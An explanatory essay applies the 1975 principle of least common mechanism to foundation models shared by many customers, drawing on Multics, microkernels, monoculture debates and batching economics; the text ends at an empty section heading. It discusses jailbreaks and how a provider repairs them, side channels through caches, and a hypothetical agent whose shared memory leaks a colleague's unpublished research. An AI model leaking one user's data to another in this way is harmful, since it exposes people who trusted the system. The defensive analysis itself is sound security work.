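# Least common mechanism and the risks of sharing one foundation model

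## What it means to share a mechanism

The principle of least common mechanism is that a secure computer system should have as little as possible that many users share and all depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it seventh among eight design principles for multi-user systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A mechanism is any working part of a system, such as a program, a piece of hardware or a table of data, and it is shared if more than one user depends on it. Large AI models now raise the same issue, since thousands of companies may send requests to one model running on one provider's machines.

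Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to "minimize the amount of mechanism common to more than one user" for two reasons. First, every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between users, especially if it contains variables that several programs can change. Second, someone must certify to every user's satisfaction that a mechanism serving everybody is accurate, correct and complete, which they presumed is harder than satisfying one or a few users. If a new function could be either a supervisor procedure common to all users or a library procedure that each user can treat as their own, they recommended the library procedure, because a user who distrusts it can replace it or do without it.

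The advice is easiest to understand in terms of the machine Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, a time-sharing computer. One processor served many people at separate terminals by switching among their programs, so that each person seemed to have a private, slower machine. The supervisor was the program that controlled the switching, roughly what is now the core of an operating system. In the simplest design they describe, a hardware register holds the lowest memory address the running program may use and the number of addresses beyond it. The hardware checks every memory reference against those two values, and only the supervisor can change them. An error in the supervisor can therefore undo the separation between any two users, and no user can opt out of it. A library, by contrast, is a collection of ready-made procedures, such as mathematical ones, that a program can call. A user's own library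 procedure has no more authority than the program that calls it.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity accountable for a program's actions a principal, and the system grants access to principals. A principal usually corresponds to one person, but a careful person may hold two (one with access to valuable files, one without), and a committee may hold one that no member can use alone. A tenant is a customer or user whose work runs on a system shared with others who have no reason to trust that work. One principal can include many tenants. If a firm forwards all its customers' questions to an AI provider through a single account, the firm is one principal on the provider's system, and the provider's separation between accounts does not separate the firm's customers from each other.

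The term "trusted computing base", which came into use after 1975, means all the hardware and software that has to work correctly for the system's security rules to hold. On the time-sharing machine, it includes the address check and the supervisor, but not a user's mathematics library. In the comments on a blog post about the principle, Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and Least Common Mechanism*, one reader suggested that Saltzer and Schroeder might have meant "keep the trusted computing base small". Another called least common mechanism the least intuitive principle on the list, because most people who hear "shared mechanism" think of shared libraries, and a library is what the 1975 text recommends.

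Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their eight principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, and said the designer should check that the trouble is either accounted for or unimportant. Least common mechanism remains in official US guidance. It has an entry in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), last revised in a minor release of August 2025. The entry, in the copy at myctrl.tools, credits the idea to a 1974 work by Popek and repeats the 1975 warning about information paths almost word for word.

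### Leakage and common failure

The principle covers two harms that have different causes and, as it turns out, different remedies. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had already drawn a similar line for a single customer who runs somebody else's program. Even if the program never touches data it has no right to, it can injure the customer in two ways: it may not perform as advertised, or it may leak the customer's data to its owner. Wrong outputs at least leave the customer with evidence. A leak generally leaves no sign at all. (The evidence is only as good as the customer's ability to check an output, which is fairly good for a payroll program and a good deal worse for a page of prose.)

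When many users share one mechanism, the bad performance Lampson describes becomes a common failure, in which their systems all fail at once because they depend on the same flawed part. The leak he describes becomes one case of harm through a channel. A channel is any path by which one party's data or behaviour affects what another party can observe or what happens to it, so the harm includes interference as well as leakage. Saltzer and Schroeder list three kinds of security violation: unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and unauthorized denial of use. One user can inflict any of the three on another through a part they share.

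Programs that share a mechanism can all suffer the same failure even if the mechanism gives them no channel for passing information to each other. Saltzer and Schroeder consider a mathematics routine that many users need on a time-sharing machine. Separate copies for each user would take up storage, and somebody would have to replace them all when a better version came out. So the designer keeps one master copy and gives each program a second address register that points to it, with permission to read and execute but not to write. The routine puts its temporary results in the calling program's own memory. No user can therefore alter the routine or leave anything in it for another user to find. (The processor and memory underneath are also shared mechanisms, with channels of their own.) But if the routine computes certain logarithms wrongly, it does so for everyone, and private copies would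 contain the same error. The commenter on the Shostack + Friends post who puzzled over libraries gave a real example, a security flaw in widely used code for decoding JPEG images, which affected a great many programs that exchanged nothing with each other.

A shared mechanism can leak information even when it works correctly. A cache, for example, keeps copies of recently requested items so that the next request for them is quicker. Suppose a cache on a shared server never returns a wrong or outdated item and never gives an item to someone without permission to see it. Two rival firms both have the right to read a certain public filing. An employee of one firm requests it, gets it in a fraction of the usual time, and can infer that someone else fetched it shortly before. Testing the cache for wrong answers would find no fault. Saltzer and Schroeder mention this sort of inference as traffic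 analysis, in which an intruder sees only the patterns of use and works out some of the content from them. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* states more generally that a covert channel is typically a side effect of the *proper* functioning of trusted software.

The cache in this example is a side channel because the victim leaks information unintentionally by doing ordinary work, and the attacker only has to watch. NIST defines a *covert channel*, by contrast, as an unintended or unauthorized channel through which "two cooperating entities" pass information against the system's security policy, without either exceeding its own access rights. Lampson's best example uses file locks. Many systems sensibly refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. But a program that may only read can send one bit by either holding a file open or closing it, and an accomplice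 receives that bit by trying to open the same file for writing. With two more files to keep time, the pair can transmit a stream of bits.

Response times can also carry information. NIST's *covert timing channel* entry describes a sender who varies its use of a resource so that a second party sees the system respond faster or slower. Lampson observed that such a signal is noisy, but that suitable coding can get a message through as long as the effect on performance is not zero. The data rate may be very low, but even a few bits a minute would be enough to leak a password, though far too slow to copy a database.

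The difference between side and covert channels matters mostly because it determines what an attacker needs. To use a covert channel, the attacker must already have a program running where the secret is, while a side-channel attacker needs only a place on the same equipment. The same physical feature, such as a shared cache, can often serve as either.

The 1975 advice to prefer a library addresses the two harms in different ways. Handling the procedure as the user's own removes the shared variables, which closes one path between users. The freedom to substitute another procedure limits common failure, but only if some users do so. If a million users each run a private copy of the same faulty routine, they can still fail together even though the routine gives them no path to one another.

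### What the users of one model share

Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 principles, recalls that mutually suspicious users had to share computers through the 1980s because separate machines were too expensive. As prices fell, he writes, "sharing turned expensive", and people came to follow the principle of least common mechanism by default rather than by intention. Large AI models have brought back something like the earlier situation, since few organisations can afford to train one and many would rather rent a model than run it.

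A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many applications then use. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, which turns a base model (the released model one starts from) into a fine-tuned model for, say, legal drafting. Inference is running the finished model to get an output. The user sends a prompt, the text of the request, and the model works from a context, which is all the text it is given at that moment: the prompt, the earlier conversation, any standing instructions from the application's developer, and any documents the application has added.

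Inference ordinarily reads the weights without changing them, so the weights are much like the shared mathematics routine. As with that routine, the temporary results must be stored somewhere. Providers often keep some of them for reuse in a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed.

Users of one model may share five things, and the two harms fall on them differently.

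| What users share | Possible channel between users | Possible common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None through the weights themselves while they stay fixed; one opens if the provider trains on users' requests | A flaw left by training is present in every application built on the model |
| Serving hardware | One tenant's load may change another's response times | An outage or a hardware fault stops everyone |
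| Caches | A fast reply may reveal that somebody sent the same text before | A faulty cache gives many users wrong results |
| Memory stores | One user's or agent's entries may reach another directly | A false entry misleads every agent that reads it |
| Training data | The model may repeat to one user a passage that another party contributed | Errors or planted text in the data affect every user of the model |

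Memory stores are newer than the rest and look least like anything on the 1975 machine. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in steps, often by calling other software and reading and writing files. Agents that work together need a common record. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from agents that kept private memories and sent each other messages to central stores open to all of them: shared documents, "blackboards" on which any agent can post, and vector stores, databases that retrieve text by similarity of meaning. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) contrasts this shared memory with distributed memory, in which each agent owns its memory and synchronizes selectively, and places most real systems between the two.

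Such a store can leak information without anyone measuring timing or colluding. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of an agent that serves a research group. One scientist runs crystallography experiments, and the agent records the methods that worked in a common "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group has been doing, the agent summarizes the playbook, including unpublished research directions. The playbook is plainly a shared variable in the original 1975 sense. Model weights can become one too. *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents* (2024) counts shared model parameters as a form of shared memory because what one agent learns is immediately available to the others.

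*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that agent systems should explicitly adopt established design principles. Its abstract highlights defense in depth, least privilege, complete mediation and psychological acceptability. Least common mechanism is not among them, although it applies more directly to a shared model than to a single-user program.

### Three positions on sharing

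There are broadly three views of what a designer should do about a shared mechanism.

- Share as little as possible: components should have no resource in common unless it is absolutely necessary, which is how myctrl.tools' *SA-8(6) Minimized Sharing* gives NIST's companion principle.
- Share one well-kept mechanism: a single copy that competent people maintain and can repair for everyone at once is safer than many copies of uneven quality.
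- Share behind enforced boundaries: users may have equipment or software in common provided that the system prevents one user's activity from affecting what another can see, a condition whose strict form is called noninterference.

NIST's catalogue includes more than one of these views. Alongside minimized sharing, it has a control, reproduced in csf.tools' *SC-4*, that assumes resources are shared and requires the system to prevent unauthorized and unintended transfer of information through them. This control is part of the baseline for moderate- and high-impact systems but not for low-impact ones. A designer can also take different views of different components. Boundaries between tenants address a leaking cache but not a flaw in the weights that all the tenants use.

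## The case for sharing as little as possible

Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle of least common mechanism to Gerald Popek, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. They cite "A Principle of Kernel Design", his two-page contribution to a conference panel that Lipner, Wulf and colleagues published as *Security kernels* (1974). A security kernel is a small, protected core of an operating system that enforces the system's access rules. Popek and the engineers who agreed with him wanted the core small because large ones had a poor security record. At the time, he knew of no major multi-user system whose protection had withstood a serious attack by skilled users.

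In *Correctness In Access Control*, Popek offers a way to decide what belongs in the kernel. He describes a system by the objects it must protect (files, terminals, running programs), the kinds of access, and the stored data about who may do what. One program decides each request and another changes the stored data. The owner also has a set of rules, T, that should always hold, such as that the accounts department may never find out why a patient was admitted. If the deciding program grants a request whenever some condition E is true, Popek replaces E with "E and T". He also adds a matching test to the program that changes the stored data, so that no request that breaks a rule can succeed.

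He admits that the proof is nearly a tautology, but it shows that a correct design is easy to write down if every request passes through one checkpoint. Nearly all the difficulty is then in building the checkpoint properly. The kernel should therefore contain everything in the model and nothing else. Engineers can then change the rest of the operating system without checking the kernel again. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for that checking because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, people rarely try the improper paths that a flaw leaves open in normal use of a system.

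Popek's model covers requests for access and explicitly excludes inferring a secret from facts that are each harmless. Lampson's 1973 note deals with information that bypasses access rules. He wanted to confine an untrusted program, meaning to stop it from passing its customer's data to anyone else, and he sorted the possible channels into three classes: storage, legitimate and covert. Storage channels are files, messages or other memory that the program can write and somebody else can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to have, such as the bill for its services, whose amount can encode data. His example of a covert channel is the program's effect on the machine's load.

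A program that calls no other program would be easy to confine, but Lampson thought this impractical because programs need at least the supervisor. He proposed instead that the customer specify what goes into each remaining channel and that the supervisor enforce it, if necessary by slowing the program down or making unneeded disk requests to hide the real ones. This can use a lot of computing resources, and he suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage might only limit its rate. Every shared resource therefore takes some work to police, even if the code that manages it has no bugs.

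Schroeder (1975), in *Security Kernel Evaluation for Multics*, used one definition to cover both correctness and confinement. A mechanism is common to two computations if it uses data that one can influence and the other can detect. The influence is direct when one program writes a value and another reads it, and indirect when one program's call changes a procedure's internal state and so alters the result of someone else's later call. A malicious user can harm others only through a flaw in a common mechanism. Programs need some common mechanism to share information, exchange messages or take turns on one processor, so Schroeder concluded that the kernel should be the least common mechanism that can provide those services.

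Everything else can be private, including programs that come with the system, as long as their changeable data is separate for each user, as with the shared mathematics routine. An error in such a program does damage only when the affected user's own computation triggers it, and Schroeder expected normal use to reveal most of these errors over time. But one user can search for an error in the kernel and use it against another user.

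### What moved out of the Multics supervisor

M.I.T. researchers tried this on Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had made protection a goal from the start in 1965. Multics gave programs different levels of authority, called rings. The most privileged part of the supervisor ran in ring zero, and a user's program could call it only at set entry points.

In *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974), Saltzer judged the system's most important known weakness to be the large number of program modules that could, in principle, compromise its protection. Schroeder, Clark and Saltzer (1977), in *The Multics Kernel Design Project*, put the total at 54,000 lines of source code, on which perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked. Ring zero contained 44,000 of those lines and had about 1,200 entry points, 157 of which users could call. Most of its code managed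 files, memory and processors, and the rest included a linker, file name lookup and support for two communication networks. The other 10,000 lines, known as the Answering Service, logged users in and kept the accounts. An auditor would have had to understand all of this without a simple statement of what the system was supposed to guarantee.

A good deal of the code was in ring zero only to save time. On the computer that first ran Multics, software simulated the rings, and a call into ring zero took much longer than an ordinary call. Schroeder explains that if procedure A called procedure B many times, it was faster to put both in the supervisor, even though only B needed protection. A later Honeywell machine enforced the rings in hardware and made the two kinds of call equally fast.

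The dynamic linker is probably the clearest example of code that did not need to be in the kernel. It connects a running program to the other procedures it refers to by name, which requires reading code that users have constructed. Many accidents had shown that badly formed code could make the linker malfunction while it had the supervisor's authority. After it was moved out of the kernel, it had only the authority of the user whose program it was linking, so the same bad input could no longer endanger everybody. The move removed 5% of the kernel's object code and, more usefully, 11% of the entry points that users could call.

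Name lookup was more awkward. A Multics file name is a path through directories, and a user may have permission to read a file but not the directories above it. The old supervisor followed the whole path itself and replied "file found" or "no access", so a refusal did not reveal whether the file existed. In the redesign by Bratt, a master's student on the project, the kernel searches only one directory at a time and the user's own code follows the path. A truthful reply at each step would reveal the names of private directories. The kernel therefore returns an identifier for any name in a directory the user may not see, even if the name does not exist, and accepts that identifier in the next search. A user who gets "no access" at the end cannot tell which identifiers belong to real directories.

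Schroeder and colleagues call this interface bizarre, but the code for managing names shrank to a quarter of its size once it was outside the kernel. They give the following savings for the whole project.

| Change | Lines saved in the kernel | State of the work in March 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the Answering Service moved out | 9,000 | Trial version built |
| Most network code moved out | 6,000 | Estimate, with the trial nearly finished |
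| Dynamic linker moved out | 2,000 | Trial version built |
| Part of system start-up moved out | 2,000 | Estimate |
| Name management moved out | 1,000 | Trial version built |
| Assembly language rewritten in PL/I, a higher-level language | 8,000 | Done for some modules |

The total is 28,000 lines, or about half the kernel. The PL/I row does not reduce sharing, because the same functions stay in the kernel and take fewer lines to write. Without that row, the saving is 20,000 lines, of which trial versions had demonstrated 12,000. Meanwhile, in the commercial product, ring zero and the next ring out almost doubled in size between September 1973 and early 1977, mainly because programmers added better error handling. On those figures, the supervisor probably gained more code than the project had found to remove.

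The changes did not slow the system much. The linker ran somewhat slower, for reasons the team thought could be fixed, while the name manager ran somewhat faster. The first version of the new Answering Service was about 3% slower. The redesigned memory manager was also slower, partly because its rewritten parts took about twice as long in PL/I as in assembly language, but the team expected the difference to matter only on a machine that was short of memory. The team also claimed that the new scheduler would perform about as well as the old one, but called this speculative because the scheduler was unfinished.

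A smaller kernel could still leak information. Multics saved disk space by marking all-zero pages in the file's map instead of storing them, and it charged users only for stored pages. When someone read an all-zero page, the system had to temporarily allocate a real one and update the accounts. A read therefore caused a write, possibly across a protection boundary, which Schroeder and colleagues recognised as a violation of Lampson's confinement goal. In principle, a program with access to secrets could signal to an outsider by choosing which pages to read.

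The Air Force, which had organised the overall plan, suspended work in October 1976, before anyone had rebuilt the whole system around the smaller kernel. The halving figure therefore combines trial results with estimates, and nobody measured it on a complete system.

### Microkernels and what their users still share

Even after all the cuts, the Multics kernel would have been too large for the formal verification methods of 1977. A microkernel is a much more drastic reduction. It leaves file systems, network code and device drivers to ordinary programs, called servers, which communicate by sending messages through the kernel.

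Jochen Liedtke's *On µ-Kernel Construction* (1995) gives the usual rule for what may stay in the kernel. A function belongs there only if moving it out, and so allowing competing versions of it, would prevent the system from doing what it has to do. Better speed does not justify keeping a function in the kernel. By this test the kernel needs little more than address spaces (each program's own view of memory), threads (the activities that run in them) and communication between threads. Liedtke's mention of competing versions is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for preferring a library.

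The difficulty, as on the first Multics machine, was that crossing a boundary was slow. In a conventional system, a program reads a file with one call to the kernel. On a microkernel, it sends a message to a file server and waits for the answer, and the processor has to switch to the server's address space and back. Liedtke reported in *Improving IPC by Kernel Design* (1993) that most microkernels needed about 100 microseconds to deliver a short message on a 50 MHz processor, while his own kernel, L3, needed 5.

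He did this with a set of changes that L4, the successor to L3, took further. The kernel passes short messages in the processor's registers, so it doesn't have to copy them through memory. It copies longer messages once, straight from sender to receiver, while other systems copied them twice. It also usually switches to the receiver without running the scheduler first. In the 1995 paper, Liedtke argued that Mach, the best-known early microkernel, was slow largely because its kernel took up so much of the processor's cache, and that this was a fault of Mach, not of microkernels in general.

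Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues (1997), in *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems*, ran Linux on top of L4 and measured a maximum throughput only 5% below that of ordinary Linux. This is good evidence that messages had come to add little overhead, but weaker evidence about how much performance is lost by sharing less, because all of Linux ran as a single server and its users shared as much as before.

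seL4, a later member of the same family, is small enough to verify. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C never do anything that a precise specification of the kernel does not allow. The work took about 20 person-years. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, but it took the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly language on trust. A kernel can also match its specification and still let one program learn about another, as the Multics page of zeros did. Later proofs covered the compiled code and the flow of information between programs, though not leaks through timing.

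Programs on seL4 still share several mechanisms. One scheduler decides which program runs next, so a program that keeps the processor busy may delay another and use the delay to send it a signal. The kernel's memory management installs the mappings that determine which memory each program can reach. The processor's caches hold data from recently run programs, and moving software out of the kernel doesn't change that.

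A server outside the kernel may also be common mechanism. A faulty file server has no authority over programs that do not use it, which is a large improvement on a fault in ring zero. But all its clients depend on it and may influence each other through it, and Schroeder's definition applies wherever the code runs. The Multics linker became private because each computation had its own copy of the linker's working data, and a single server for everybody does not provide separate copies.

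### From leakage to common failure

By 2003 many people had a computer to themselves, and its operating system was private in Schroeder's sense, since nothing one owner did to a copy of Windows changed anybody else's copy. Daniel Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the copies were still dangerous because they were all alike. An attacker who finds a flaw in one has found it in nearly all of them. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can then use each victim to attack the next. Geer's group called this uniformity a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop so uniformly that a single disease can destroy it.

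Geer and his co-authors also blamed Microsoft for integrating its applications so closely with Windows, which made the product more complex and made it harder for customers to leave. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in a critical industry. Their publisher was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors. Other security specialists soon disputed both the biological analogy and the remedy. The proposal would also have given limited protection, since a flaw in one system could still stop half the machines.

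The 1975 case for private programs depends on who can trigger an error. Schroeder said that only the affected user's computation would cause one in a private program, except when the program was borrowed from another user. He was thinking of other users on the same machine, who had no way to interfere with a private program. Most computers now routinely take in data from strangers, and the sender of a malformed picture can trigger an error in the recipient's own copy of the decoding software.

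His argument also assumes that the system's programmers planted nothing harmful. In a footnote, he treats a borrowed program as a special case of common mechanism, in which the shared data is the code, which the lender writes and the borrower runs. By the same reasoning, a supplier has a one-way channel to everyone who runs its software, even if each of them runs a separate copy.

Suppose a designer moves a faulty image decoder out of a shared kernel and into a library that each of 10,000 users runs privately. Before the move, one malicious image could expose every user's data. Now it exposes only the data of the user who opens it, which is the improvement the engineers of the 1970s wanted. But every copy of the library still has the flaw, and an attacker can send the image to all 10,000 users.

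### When the shared part cannot be split

The Multics team could remove the linker because it was a distinct function, even though its code was entangled with other code. But a provider generally cannot take out the weights of a foundation model that serve one tenant and leave the rest shared, and no auditor can check the weights line by line. A tenant that can afford to run its own copy of the model no longer shares the provider's caches and scheduler, but the copy has all the flaws of the original.

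In such a case, the principle calls for reducing what the shared part can affect. Schroeder gives an example from memory management. When memory runs short, the system has to choose which page to move out on behalf of all users. He suggested running the code that makes this choice in a less privileged ring than the code that moves the pages. The choosing code would receive statistics on how much each page was used, but could not read the contents or find out which file a page belonged to. At worst, it could deny people the use of their memory. If the owners of the system considered that less serious than a leak, they could verify the choosing code less carefully than the rest.

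The same separation is possible around a model. Ordinary code can check which records a customer may see before it puts any into the context. A flaw in the weights may then spoil the answer, but it cannot disclose another customer's record that is not in the context. If the context holds every customer's records and the model has to decide which to mention, the weights become part of the access control, and every customer also has to trust them to keep its records private.

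Schroeder also suggested putting the strictest controls on information flow in the bottom layer of the kernel and the mechanisms for voluntary sharing above it. Those upper mechanisms would then be common only to users whom the bottom layer already allowed to exchange information. A provider could similarly keep a separate cache and memory store for each customer while using the same weights for all of them. It would lose some of the savings from reuse, since it would sometimes process identical text more than once.

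Saltzer and Schroeder mention reliably recording compromises as a fallback for harm that nobody can prevent. They compare this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can break into but not without visible damage. A log of which records went into which context could similarly reveal a compromise of a shared model, though it would be of little help against an attacker who learns something only from how quickly replies arrive.

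Their warning is also specifically about mechanisms on which *all* users depend. A tenant that can switch to another model, or do its most sensitive work without one, keeps some of the freedom that a library gave the users of a time-sharing machine. Switching takes preparation, because a product tuned to one model's behaviour may not work properly with another, so the company needs to test it first.

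## The case for sharing one well-kept mechanism

A company that writes its own component to avoid depending on a shared one also has to find and fix the errors in it. Suppose twenty firms each need a program that decides which employee may open which file, and each can afford five weeks of expert review. If they pool that money on one shared program, it gets a hundred weeks of review instead of five. Probably no one would pay for a proof like seL4's for a kernel with a single user.

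Economy of mechanism, the first of the eight principles in the 1975 list, supports pooling. The principle is to keep a design as small and simple as possible so that reviewers can check it for errors. By that standard, one access-checking program is better than twenty. But Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a mechanism that serves everybody is harder to certify. The twenty firms probably have different rules about files, and a program that accommodates all of them will be larger than any one firm needs, so the hundred weeks will accomplish less than they seem to.

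The two principles agree in a case like the Multics linker. After it moved out of the kernel, reviewers still had only one program to read, and users could no longer reach each other through it. The principles conflict when users also want protection from common failure, because that requires differently written linkers, and somebody would have to review each additional one.

A foundation model meets only half of the standard, since it is one mechanism but not a small one. Reviewers can't inspect the weights as they would a program, so they mostly try inputs and look at the outputs, which is a weaker check. A widely used model gets more testing than an obscure one, but the case for sharing a model depends less on inspection than on repair and cost.

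### Repair and early warning

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier took back part of the argument he had made in 2003 as one of Geer's co-authors. He still thought monocultures were dangerous, but said their critics had played down the cost of diversity. A company that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs more expertise and money, though not twice as much, because some of the knowledge overlaps. In his view, one operating system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that less expert staff have configured. He also doubted that two systems provide much diversity, comparing them with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grow.

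Schneier added that computers with the same software are less alike than the word "monoculture" suggests. By his rough figures, the Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. The others had different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. Customers of a hosted model have less of this accidental protection, because their requests all reach the same weights on one provider's servers. Any variety comes from the applications, which differ in their instructions, their filters and the data they give the model.

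Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, in *Application Communities*, proposed using sameness as a defence. Independent copies of one program monitor their own execution for flaws and attacks, and a copy that detects something warns the rest. The researchers studied how large such a community has to be and how much extra work each member must do. The scheme is useful because the copies are alike. A warning about a flaw in one program is of little use to people who run another. The scheme also creates a new path for information between users, because a warning reveals to the others that somebody has been attacked.

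The provider of a hosted model can do something similar from one place. If a customer reports a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to withhold), the provider can put a filter in front of the model, change its standing instructions or replace its weights. Every customer's next request then goes to the corrected system, and customers don't have to install anything. The provider can also look for the same attack in other customers' traffic, which no single customer could do, though it has to examine their requests.

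Released weights, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to repair. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have or make anyone switch. A firm that fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the work on the new one. Attackers can keep the flawed version and search it for more weaknesses on their own machines, where no provider sees the attempts. Some of the attacks they find may also work on the corrected model.

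Even on a provider's own servers, repairing weights is less exact than patching a program. A programmer can correct the line that misreads a picture, but a developer who trains a model to refuse one kind of request changes weights that other answers also depend on, and a reworded request may still succeed. Central repair is also a common mechanism, because a bad update reaches all customers as quickly as a good one. A firm that runs released weights can test a new version first and decide when to adopt it.

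### What sharing saves

The economic pressure to share a model starts with training, which costs the same whether one customer uses the model or a million do. If training cost $100 million, fifty customers would have to cover $2 million each, while ten thousand would have to cover $10,000 each. The cumulative cost of running models, or inference, has also risen to about the cost of training, and in some cases above it, according to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025).

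Sharing also reduces the cost of inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. *Who Needs DRAM?* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Each parameter takes two bytes, so the processor reads 140 GB of weights to produce one token. All the other data, mainly the KV cache, comes to less than 1.4 GB.

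Providers therefore process requests in batches. The processor reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for every request in the batch. With 32 requests, each one's share of the 140 GB of weights is about 4.4 GB, assuming a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Each request also has its own KV cache, which is not shared across the batch. If that added the full 1.4 GB, the total would be 5.8 GB per request.

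Erdil gives a formula for the batch size at which the saving runs out. Suppose a model has N parameters of p bytes each, and a chip can read B bytes and do C arithmetic operations per second. For a batch of b requests, reading the weights takes pN/B seconds, and the arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds because each parameter requires about two operations per request. The chip can do both at once, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two. The two times are equal when b = pC/(2B), which does not depend on the size of the model. Erdil's figures for the H100, an Nvidia chip, are 10¹⁵ operations and 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so with two-byte parameters the break-even point is about 300 requests.

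Applied to the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, and ignoring the time the chips spend exchanging data, the formula gives these values for one step:

| Requests in the batch | Weights read per request | Time to read weights | Time for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 GB | 5.3 ms | 0.02 ms |
| 32 | 4.4 GB | 5.3 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 128 | 1.1 GB | 5.3 ms | 2.2 ms |
| 300 | 0.5 GB | 5.3 ms | 5.3 ms |

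A customer running a private copy with only three requests at a time would use about a hundred times as much processor time per token as a provider with full batches, without getting faster answers. Above 300 requests, a larger batch slows each step without reducing the processor time per token.

*Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports measurements that follow this pattern for one part of a model, the output layer that scores every possible next token. On an older Nvidia chip, the A100, with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the layer took 68.4 microseconds per token for a single request and 1.07 in a batch of 64, almost exactly a 64-fold reduction. Increasing the batch size another 64-fold, to 4,096 requests, only reduced the time per token to 0.34 microseconds.

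Real systems usually use batches smaller than the break-even point, because chips that work together have to exchange data, and the amount grows with the batch. In Erdil's fuller model, which includes this exchange, an efficient arrangement for a 70-billion-parameter model is eight chips and a batch of 127 requests. For five well-known models with some common speed-ups, the efficient batch ranges from 58 to 247 requests.

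The saving is also smaller at first for a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only some of them for each token. If each token uses one expert in eight, a single request reads an eighth of those weights. In a batch of 32, different requests need different experts, so the processor reads nearly 99% of the expert weights. Each request's share falls only about fourfold, compared with 32-fold for a dense model.

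Training and batching therefore favour different amounts of sharing. A customer that can always fill batches of a few hundred requests loses little by moving from the provider's shared servers to its own. But each new customer lowers the training cost per customer, so even a large customer has a reason to use the same weights as everyone else. At least for customers with enough traffic, cost makes the common failures that come from shared weights harder to avoid than leakage through shared servers.

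Atmer and colleagues propose sharing the reading of weights far beyond one batch. They would send a model's weights continuously around a 1,000 km ring of optical fibre, and up to 88,000 chips could read them as they pass. They estimate that this would cut the power for delivering weights by over 75%. This is a design study, not a working system. All those chips would depend on one server to put the right weights on the ring.

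### Which attacks diversity stops

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that the warning about monocultures oversimplifies, and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence once one considers how attackers will react. Much of the detail is in an earlier report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), which Schneider and Birman co-wrote after a workshop for the US Air Force in October 2007. The Air Force planned to require almost identical software on all its new desktop computers and wanted to know the risks.

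They divided attacks into three kinds, according to who introduced the weakness. Configuration attacks exploit how an administrator or user has set up a machine. Uniformity helps against these attacks because experts can work out one safe set-up and apply it everywhere, whereas in a varied collection at least one machine is likely to have a mistake. The participants believed that such mistakes were the main source of vulnerability at the time, but they had no data to confirm this and suggested that the National Security Agency could check.

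Technology attacks exploit programmers' errors, and a monoculture makes these attacks worse. Birman and Schneider recommended keeping one program but having the computer randomly rearrange each copy, for example by changing where it stores things in memory. An attack that relies on a particular memory address then usually fails. Windows Vista already did this for the operating system, unlike Windows XP, so they advised the Air Force to switch to Vista quickly.

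This defence works only with some probability, and researchers had already defeated some versions. It also tends to turn a takeover into a crash, which is little help to a military commander who needs the system to keep running. Rearranged copies are harder to debug, and nobody had a good way to measure how much diversity a given method provided.

Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and use the trust that its neighbours place in it. Diversity can help this kind of attacker, who needs only one weak machine and has more kinds to try. Suppose an office has five computers, and any operating system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use. If all five run the same system, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting in. If they run five different systems with independent flaws, the chance of getting into at least one is 41%, and if the machines trust each other,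 one is enough to take over the office. Without that trust, the attacker can take over all five only if every system has a flaw, which has a 0.001% chance of happening.

Birman and Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with the uniform desktops, add automated diversity, and redesign its networks so that machines trusted each other less. They listed the savings from uniformity as easier administration, less retraining when staff move, and education costs spread over more users, but did not try to estimate what the alternative would cost. They also warned against running many servers on one virtual machine manager, the software that divides a physical computer among them, because whoever breaks into it controls them all.

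The part about configuration applies fairly well to foundation models, because a provider's specialists can set safer defaults than most application developers would choose. Automated diversity would not stop jailbreaks. Its random changes have to leave a program's behaviour the same, and a jailbreak works through the model's ordinary behaviour, so rearranging the weights in memory would leave it just as effective. Such changes could still protect the software that serves the model. Schneider's report identified the same gap in 2008 for web standards, where diversity did not help against attacks on what an interface is designed to do. The alternative is to use models that behave differently, which costs more and helps only if they do not make the same mistakes.

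### One algorithm for every decision

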